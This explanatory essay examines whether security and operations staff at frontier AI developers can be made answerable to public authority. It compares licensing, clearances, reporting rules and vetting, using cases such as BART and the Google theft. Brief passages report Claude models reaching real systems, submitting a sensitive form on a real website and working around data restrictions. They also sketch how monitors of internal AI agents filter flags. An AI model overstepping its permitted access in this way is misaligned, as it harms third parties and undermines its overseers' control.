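# Whether staff at AI companies can be made answerable to public authority

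## Who has access to frontier models and whom they answer to

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer and without its filters and monitoring. Security and operations staff are the employees and contractors who guard, run, test or monitor the models and the systems that hold them. Some of them can copy the weights, switch off a model's safeguards or keep an incident quiet.

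By default, staff with access to frontier models answer to their employer. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to make them also answer to public authority, meaning a court, legislature, regulator, prosecutor or executive agency that acts under law for the public. The proposals borrow professional codes from engineering, security clearances from defence contracting, legal reporting duties from banking, and whistleblower laws and on-site outside inspectors from several industries. Staff have also tried collectively refusing to do what their company wants. Whether any of this would bind a particular person depends on what that person can access and who can dismiss them.

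### What each role could do or conceal

Weight custodians have permission to copy, move or delete a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed limiting their number at any company that wants protection against insiders: 20 people able to make copies, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 100 able to run any code on the weights with limited output. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

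The limit on output slows a thief down. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts code and data freely but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model from that server would take about 285 years. Because a compressed copy can still perform well, RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively a tenth of their stored size or less. At a tenth, copying would take about 28 years. The limit doesn't apply to custodians who may make full copies, so RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each copy.

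Infrastructure and security engineers may not have permission to access the weights, but they build the system that grants permissions and the log that records their use. One of these engineers could expand a colleague's permissions or keep a transfer out of the log. RAND recommends requiring two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way for either to bypass the other.

After something goes wrong, incident responders work out what happened and write the first account of it. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A responder who files an event as a routine configuration error has largely decided that the state will not hear of it.

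Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often with the safeguards switched off to see everything the models can do. Their mistakes can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, tested without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment gave them internet access. The company called this partly a failure of operational security. An evaluator could also distort a result, or leave out the test most likely to delay a release.

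Abuse-monitoring staff review suspicious use of a model and suspend accounts. Other staff monitor the AI agents that work on the company's own code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from public materials how a developer might do this: software flags activity, filters narrow the flags, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. In such a system, whoever sets the filters decides which flagged activity staff never review.

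Contractors can fill several of these posts. They are paid by another firm, which has its own managers and its own reasons to please the AI company that hired it.

The groups are small by the standards of large technology companies. Jeffrey (2024), who left Anthropic in 2022, reports in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the company's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people by February 2024. Many more people know research secrets. A further RAND report notes that algorithmic insights sit in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A ceiling of 20 custodians does not prevent such leaks.

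### What is known of security at the companies

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access does harm, on purpose or by mistake. RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and how well a developer should expect to withstand insider risk depends on which level it has reached.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
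| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security level 2 (SL2) does not cover threats from insiders, though RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In 2024, RAND judged its highest level, SL5, to be out of reach.

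Outsiders cannot say with confidence where each company stands. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some much lower. She added that some researchers still kept weights on laptops. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to securing weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

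The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This holds only if leaks don't count as theft, because RAND had already identified one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that further unpublished cases are likely. In one case described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the US Justice Department charged a Google employee, who began with valid credentials, with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China.

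The best-documented lapse of 2026 involved a contractor. In April Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to about 40 companies so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary of the report, the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group guessed where the model was by using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

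An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed part of this to CBS News, saying in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had so far detected no breach beyond it. The contractor's role and the guesswork rest on Bloomberg's reporting. None of these accounts describes the weights leaving the company. The group used the model but, according to Bloomberg's source, not for cyberattacks. Even so, one person two contracts away from Anthropic's board was enough to give the group access to a model the company had thought too dangerous for general release. David Lindner, the security chief of another firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen.

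Public authority seems to have followed the story partly through the newspapers. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, cites Reuters for the unauthorised access. (Anthropic may have told officials privately as well.)

### Manager, chief executive, board

An engineer at a frontier developer reports to a manager, who reports to a head of security or research. That head reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board of directors. Each can overrule the people below them, and in nearly every US state the company can dismiss an employee without giving a reason.

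Outsiders cannot easily tell who in this chain holds which power. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from published safety frameworks and enacted regulation, and looked for the person who carries out each action. They found nobody named to look after access policy, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict a model, or report incidents. They found a named official who could expand a model's deployment, but none who could reduce it. They add that people responsible for these tasks may exist inside the companies.

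Plans for tighter security can leave final authority with the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written with help from AI companies' security chiefs, including OpenAI's. It would place the most sensitive work in rooms built to the US government's rules for classified facilities, where nobody works alone. A government official accredits such rooms for classified work, but the draft gives that job to the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager. It also leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expresses doubt that ordinary commercial background checks are sufficient, which is the argument for graded vetting with some government help.

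Information for the government also passes through the company. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data, and that some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did so in the company's name and chose how much detail to give.

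The duty of loyalty, an employee's legal duty to act for the employer and keep its confidences, is one of several things that keep staff inside this chain. California's Labor Code, which covers staff at Anthropic's and OpenAI's headquarters, requires employees to substantially comply with their employer's directions unless those directions are unlawful. The duty therefore covers orders that are reckless but legal, a much larger class than unlawful ones.

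Confidentiality agreements turn the general duty of confidentiality into a contract that lists secrets and threatens damages, and some companies have added non-disparagement agreements that forbid criticism after an employee leaves. Pay in shares also gives employees a reason not to leave or cross their employer, even if nobody threatens them. Technology companies usually pay part of a salary in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. At companies whose valuations have multiplied within a year or two, those shares may be worth more than the employee has ever earned.

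Staff on work visas depend even more on their employers. An engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, needs an employer's sponsorship and generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A quarrel with a manager can therefore put the family's life in the US at risk. Thiergart described the share of technical staff without US citizenship as extremely high, based on informal impressions from dealing with the companies.

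The board is at the top of the company, and some boards have duties that look public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a benefit to society alongside profit. OpenAI's business is also one, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter.

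But a board of this kind is not a public authority. Voters and their representatives do not choose its members. It cannot compel evidence from outsiders or punish crimes, and nobody outside the company has a right to appeal to it. If the directors strike the balance badly, Delaware law lets stockholders with large enough holdings sue them, but members of the public who are harmed cannot use that provision. A non-profit board is a little more answerable to public authority, because a state attorney general can enforce its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025. An engineer who takes a concern to the board has raised it at the company's highest level, but not with anyone outside the company.

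### Loyalty to whom

People who call for loyal staff can mean at least four kinds of loyalty: to a person, to the firm, to the firm's stated mission or to the law. In ordinary times these coincide, so the ambiguity causes little trouble.

Suppose a chief executive tells an incident responder to leave an event out of a legally required report. A responder loyal to the executive would leave it out. One loyal to the company would ask whether a cover-up might harm it more than the event itself, and might well refuse. Loyalty to the mission could lead to either choice. A responder who believes the company exists to make AI safe could report the event for that reason, or hide it in the belief that a scandal would help a more careless rival take the lead. A responder loyal to the law would report the event.

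The four are hard to tell apart from outside, and sometimes from inside. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. An observer could have attributed this to affection for him, the value of their shares or a sincere view of the mission.

Mission loyalty is also a security weakness. RAND warns that a foreign recruiter can hide who he is and fit his story to the target's beliefs. He may offer an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast a chance to help slow it down, or appeal to openness with one who thinks the company is too secretive. Strong convictions about AI are common among the people who take these jobs. Those convictions may make employees braver about reporting a danger, but a recruiter can also exploit them.

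### Four questions for any mechanism

A code, clearance or statute may look impressive on paper and bind no one. Four questions sort the cases:

1. Does the person owe a duty to a body outside the company?
2. Can they learn of a breach?
3. Do they have a lawful route to report it?
4. Who can punish them, and who can protect them?

A US federal mine inspector does well on all of them. The inspector works for the Mine Safety and Health Administration, part of the Labor Department, and swears the civil servant's oath to the Constitution. Under the Mine Act, an inspector who believes that an operator has broken the law must issue a citation. Inspectors may enter mines without warning, and the agency must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. Inspectors don't need a hotline because the citation is itself the report, and they can immediately order miners out of an area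 in imminent danger. The mine's owner can complain about an inspector but cannot stop the inspector's pay. The government can discipline an inspector, or prosecute one who takes a bribe, and federal whistleblower law protects one who reports wrongdoing in the agency.

None of that guarantees a good inspection. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and the agency's internal review found that its own inspectors had missed serious problems there. The mine's head of security had trained his guards to announce inspectors' arrivals over the radio to warn the people underground. He could have reported this to the agency at any time, but his job and salary came from the company. A jury convicted him in 2011 of lying to investigators about the warnings and of trying to destroy documents.

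A weight custodian at a frontier developer starts out much closer to the guard's position than to the inspector's. The custodian may be the first to see a breach but, unless a special law applies, has no duty to report it to any outside body. The people best placed to punish the custodian for reporting it also set the custodian's pay.

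## Professional codes and licences

Doctors, lawyers and bridge engineers answer to a licensing body as well as to the people who pay them. A profession can hold its members to its rules even against an employer's wishes when it has a code that puts the public first, a licence that everyone doing the work must hold, and a body that can withdraw the licence. In the United States, for example, plans for a public bridge generally need a licensed engineer's seal. A manager can dismiss an engineer who refuses to seal an unsafe design, but the replacement also needs a licence and would risk losing it by sealing the design. Where the work needs no licence, the manager can give it to anyone willing to do it.

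### Codes with and without a licence behind them

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, requires engineers to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. If an employer insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

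The code also requires engineers to keep their employer's information confidential, except where the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. In one case, an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement learned of safety violations and told no outsider, and NSPE's ethics board judged this unethical.

State licensing boards, unlike NSPE, can take away an engineer's licence, and many have put a similar duty to notify into their own rules. But many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products from licensing, and most American engineers never obtain a licence.

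Software staff who belong to a professional society are more likely to be in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or the IEEE, a society for electrical and electronics engineers. Both societies have codes of ethics, but neither code is tied to a licence. IEEE members agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", but the clause does not specify a recipient, so a member who tells only a manager has arguably complied. The ACM code requires computing professionals to report signs of risk. It states that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but also that capricious or misguided reports can do harm.

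The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but an expelled member can go on working as a programmer. Don Gotterbarn, who led the code's 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but not many.

### An experiment with the ACM code

A code without penalties might still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. They told the rest that the backbone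 was the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One dilemma was whether to put work data on a personal hard drive to continue at home.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who had the code of ethics and those who did not, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code of ethics would have built such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

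The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a vignette about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose one of the two actions, against 59 per cent of those without it, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Participants were also only saying what they would do, with nothing at stake. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

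Knowing a real case may influence people more than reading a code. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have built the software. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story, so these nineteen may have differed from the others in other ways. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities.

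The experiment gives AI companies little reason to expect much from handing new staff a code, but it did not test a code that people could lose their careers for breaking.

### Why licensing of software engineers stalled

Texas became the first US state to license software engineers in 1998. NCEES, the council that sets licensing examinations for American engineers, began running a national examination for them in 2013. In February 2018 it decided to discontinue the examination, which had drawn only 81 candidates over five sittings. Only 19 had registered for the April 2018 sitting, and the last sitting took place in April 2019. In April 2017 the software examination had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018).

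Tim Miller, who ran the council's examinations, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards were not regulating the profession. Developers could write software for almost any employer without a licence, so few had a reason to get one. Another obstacle, according to IEEE-USA InSight, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination covering subjects that many competent software engineers had not studied. The ACM had opposed licensing since 1999, when its governing council called it premature.

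The low numbers show weak demand for an optional licence, but they are poor evidence about a compulsory one, because people will sit an examination if they must pass it to work.

### The BART engineers

A licence also does little for an engineer whose employer does not need licensed staff. Robert Bruder, a licensed electrical engineer, monitored the installation of control equipment at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the public rail agency around San Francisco. He thought BART and its contractors were supervising the work unprofessionally, and his managers did not respond when he told them so.

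Two colleagues had similar trouble over the automatic train control. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had been writing memos about it since 1969, and in one he predicted a failure that would stop a train every three and a half hours. Max Blankenzee, a programmer, received vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Stephen Unger, an engineer who took up their case within the IEEE, gives the fullest account (Unger, in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*).

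In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later told the press about the dispute. After a public meeting in February 1972 the board backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management then worked out who had talked to Helix and, although BART was a public body, dismissed all three in early March without written reasons. Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART* reports that Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

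On 2 October 1972, three weeks after passenger service began, a short circuit turned a command to slow down into a command to speed up. The train overran Fremont station, injuring several people. Independent studies also broadly confirmed the engineers' criticisms.

Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help just before the board met. Its members investigated, sided with the three and sent the state senate a report that led to a legislative inquiry. They could not get BART's top managers to meet them. Some of the society's officers accused the investigating chapter of breaking a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge, but by the end of 1972 the society had withdrawn from the case, apparently because of pressure from members who worked for the contractors, according to Unger's encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit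 Case*.

In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. It asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so that an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. The IEEE took no position on the facts of the case.

Soon afterwards the three settled, reportedly for $75,000. They had sued for $885,000, but they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The court therefore never ruled on the IEEE's argument.

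In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure to support members whose careers suffered because they followed its code, and in 1996 it added an ethics hotline. Its leadership shut the hotline and other support services in 1997 and 1998, and in 2005 barred the ethics committee from disputes between employees and employers. Members who campaigned to restore the services give this history in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, and report that the board never published its reasons. One of them, Elden (2015), adds in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* that the engineers in all three major cases the IEEE had supported had already been fired when help came.

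The IEEE could give the three BART engineers an award and $750 each, but it could not reinstate them or make BART fix its trains. A regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, did have power over the trains. Its *Decision No. 87376* (1977) records that commission staff listed 67 safety-related items that needed correction, and that in September 1976 the commission ordered BART to carry out four urgent measures.

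### The SEC's rule for lawyers

Lawyers who work on US companies' securities filings answer to a public regulator as well as to their profession. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it. The SEC's rule, 17 CFR Part 205, took effect in 2003 and applies to both in-house and outside lawyers.

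A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation, such as a serious breach of securities law, must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then investigate. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must take the matter to the board's audit committee, to other independent directors or to the full board. A junior lawyer can comply by telling a supervising lawyer, who takes over the duty.

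The rule allows a lawyer to tell the SEC without the client's consent, but does not require it. The lawyer may do so to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to repair such an injury when the company used the lawyer's services to cause it, or to stop the company from committing perjury or deceiving the SEC. The SEC had also proposed requiring outside lawyers whose warnings went unheeded to resign and notify it that they had done so. Many lawyers objected that this would destroy clients' trust, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

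Suppose a similar rule applied to the incident responder whose chief executive wants an event left out of a legally required report. The responder would have to tell the independent directors, and could go to the regulator if they did nothing. The directors could not later claim ignorance. But if they chose to keep quiet and the responder was afraid to go further, the regulator would still not learn of the event.

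The SEC can censure lawyers who break the rule, or bar them from practising before it. That threat works because securities lawyers need to appear before the SEC or prepare documents for it. An engineer at a frontier developer does not depend on any regulator's permission in this way.

### The case for licensing a few frontier AI staff

If AI staff needed a licence to work, a regulator could withdraw it. But most licensing proposals for AI have concerned companies or models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Under either plan, an employee who copied a model's weights would still answer only to the employer.

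A personal licence could be required only for a few dangerous acts, such as approving a copy of the weights, switching off safeguards outside a test or signing an incident report to the state. RAND's proposed ceiling of 20 people per developer able to copy the weights would mean about 100 licences across five developers. A regulator could interview every licence holder, which would be impossible if all programmers in the country needed a licence.

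A licence for these acts would let staff refuse to carry them out, as an engineer can refuse to approve an unsafe bridge. The licence would apply at every employer, so someone who lost it for hiding an incident at one developer could not take a similar post at another. If it also required staff to notify the regulator, a worried custodian would know whom to tell and have a legal reason to speak despite a confidentiality agreement.

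Nuclear power is a closer precedent than bridge design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the individuals who work a reactor's controls, and a power company may not let anyone else do so except supervised trainees. The commission can fine these operators or revoke their licences, although a private company pays them. But an operator's licence covers a particular plant and expires when the job there ends, so the employer can end the licence by dismissing the operator. A licence for frontier AI staff would have the same weakness unless it outlasted the job and the law separately protected staff from dismissal.

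### Objections to licensing

Licensing requires a standard against which a board can judge someone's work. Engineers have well-tested methods for calculating the load on a beam, but nobody has an equally settled method for deciding whether tests have shown a model to be safe. A board that punished evaluators for honest disagreement would teach them to write cautious, uninformative reports. This is less of a problem for the custodians of a model's weights, because a board can check whether two people approved a copy and whether anyone altered the log, even if experts disagree about how many custodians a company should have. This is a reason to have licensing rules cover custody of the weights and false incident reports first, and judgments about a model's safety later.

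Capture by the companies is harder to avoid. A licensing board needs members who understand frontier systems, and many such people work for the developers or own shares in them. The Californian engineers' society had this problem when some of its members worked for BART's contractors. Professions can also use their rules to protect their members' incomes. NSPE's code forbade engineers to compete for work on price until the Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. An AI licensing board might demand experience that only the largest developers can provide, which would keep out smaller rivals and independent evaluators. Members from outside the industry would help, but they'd still depend on the developers for much of their information.

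The work can also move abroad. An engineer needs a licence from the state where the bridge will stand, but a custodian in London or Singapore can copy weights held on a server in Oregon. Lawmakers could respond by barring any developer that sells in the United States from letting an unlicensed person copy its weights anywhere. But to enforce that rule against an overseas office, the regulator would probably have to rely on the developer's own record of who made each copy.

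## Vetting and security clearance

Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before they get sensitive access and for as long as they keep it. It covers debts, foreign contacts and job offers from rivals, which a licensing board learns little about, though the board can judge whether someone is competent and follows the rules of the trade. A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information. The government can withdraw it, and an engineer at a defence contractor who loses a clearance cannot continue classified work, even if the contractor wants to keep them.

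Model weights are not classified merely because they are valuable, so a custodian can handle them without a security clearance. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute for clearance, meant for companies that want to keep their models from the most capable states. It copies much of the government's procedure, but the company decides who passes.

### From grading the post to withdrawing access

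The US government starts vetting by grading each national security post by the damage its holder could do. OPM's *Position Designation System* (2017) gives three grades: noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive and special-sensitive. Even the lowest grade is for posts whose holders could cause "significant or serious damage" to national security, according to the federal rule in eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. A post can be given one of these grades even if its holder never sees a classified document.

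The SL5 draft has five grades, called sensitivity levels or SenLs. The company grades every post by its access to the most capable models and to critical security systems, and reviews the grades every year.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
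| SenL-2 | Much the same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and their references | Also to give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems; new screening every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

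Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the government's long questionnaire about an applicant's past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Government investigators check the answers against official records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access.

The closest government model for weight custodians may be the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712. It covers people who work with nuclear weapons or with the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, many of them employees of the private contractors that run the weapons plants. They need the department's highest clearance and must also be found fit for the work each year. The programme requires a medical assessment, a psychological evaluation, random drug and alcohol tests,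 a counterintelligence evaluation that can include a polygraph, and separate annual reviews by a supervisor, a manager and the department's security staff.

After the investigation, officials called adjudicators decide whether to grant a clearance. They apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which since 2017 has given all federal agencies the same 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that lessen it. For example, a large debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. Adjudicators consider the applicant as a whole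 and resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) treat investigator and adjudicator as separate roles with separate training. The SL5 draft leaves its own decision criteria to a companion document.

Monitoring matters because people change after they are hired. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, and now relies largely on automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. These checks miss behaviour that only colleagues see. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an airman with a top-secret clearance, shared classified documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had known he was looking at intelligence he did not need but had not told security officials everything they knew. The Human Reliability Program is meant to prevent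 such failures by requiring everyone in it to report a colleague's worrying behaviour.

The last step is to withdraw access. A supervisor in the nuclear programme who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off the sensitive work at once, and an inquiry follows. The SL5 draft also provides for suspending access when signs of risk appear.

### What a company cannot do by itself

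Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, but that companies may still need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation to vet staff well enough.

A company cannot get clearances for its staff just by asking, because, according to RAND, an applicant must need classified information for official duties and a government agency must sponsor them. Federal vetting covers the government's contractors as well as its own employees, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, but a contractor needs a contract that calls for it. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, which would exclude a large part of the workforce if Thiergart is right about how many technical staff are not citizens. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equal standard.

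Private vetting is also weaker because the applicant risks less by lying. A false answer on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison, while an applicant who lies on a company's form would usually just lose the job. And the company cannot search the intelligence agencies' files to find out whether a reference works for a foreign service.

The law also limits how a company can investigate its own staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers to screen staff with lie detectors. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer require a medical examination of existing staff only if it is job-related and necessary for the business, so a company that copied the nuclear programme's psychological evaluations would have to justify them on those grounds.

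California, where several of the developers are based, has a further statute on investigative reports, which applies when an employer hires an agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in a separate document, name the agency and get written permission. The agency generally may not mention arrests that led to no conviction, or convictions more than about seven years old. If a neighbour or friend says something damaging in an interview, the agency may pass it on only if it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with another source, or if the person interviewed is the best possible source. This last rule would affect the reference interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5, where much of the useful information would be one person's impression.

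The limit on old convictions does not apply if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for them. A regulation on frontier developers could therefore allow a check that a company may not order on its own.

California's privacy law also gives employees rights over the data their employer collects about them, and Illinois requires written consent before a company takes fingerprints or face scans. Thiergart and colleagues list both as open problems for monitoring. The restrictions on custodians who leave would also be hard to enforce. California voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor, so a departing custodian can join a rival immediately, though they must still keep the company's secrets.

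Federal civil rights law raises a similar difficulty over foreign ties. An employer may not reject people because of their national origin. The law makes an exception for posts that require clearance under a federal security programme, but a company's private scheme does not qualify. A company that decided on its own to keep everyone born in China away from its model weights would therefore risk a lawsuit, while a defence contractor following the government's clearance decisions would not.

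These are reasons to want the government involved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security. But vetting would still be inaccurate with the government involved, because spies and thieves are rare.

### Why most people flagged are innocent

A hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would steal its models given the chance. Its vetting check catches 80 per cent of those 5 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

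| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steal | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Would not steal | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |

The check finds 4 of the 5 thieves, but it also flags about 250 innocent people. Only about 1 in 63 of those flagged would steal. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 5 per cent of its honest staff and still employ one thief.

No published evidence shows that any company has a check that predicts theft this accurately. The US National Research Council did a similar calculation for polygraphs in 2003. It imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies. That test would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 loyal employees, but it would miss 8 of the 10 spies.

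A second check on the people flagged would help. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 3 thieves and 12 innocent people would remain under suspicion, so about one in five suspects would be guilty. But the two checks together would miss nearly 2 of the company's 5 thieves. Real checks are also seldom independent. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may raise concerns in the questionnaire, the interview and the travel records, all for the same innocent reason.

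Vetting staff according to the sensitivity of their posts is more useful. Suppose the hypothetical company checks only 50 people, RAND's limit on the number with direct access to the model weights. It would wrongly flag two or three and could investigate each case properly. A flagged person would be no more likely to be guilty than before, but a mistaken suspicion does much less damage when it leads to a careful interview rather than dismissal.

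Dual authorisation makes the company less reliant on getting each vetting judgment right. Under the SL5 draft, two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure rooms without an escort.

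At the invented company, one employee in 1,000 would steal. If the company paired employees at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. Real pairs are less safe, because a thief can recruit a friend, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The federal guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

### The theft at Google

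Linwei Ding, the Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets, got past the safeguards of a company with far more security staff than most AI developers have.

Google hired him in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres. From May 2022 he pasted confidential material about Google's chips and supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Weeks after he began copying the material, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

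Google noticed an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. Ding told a Google investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had kept no copies. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Its security cameras showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

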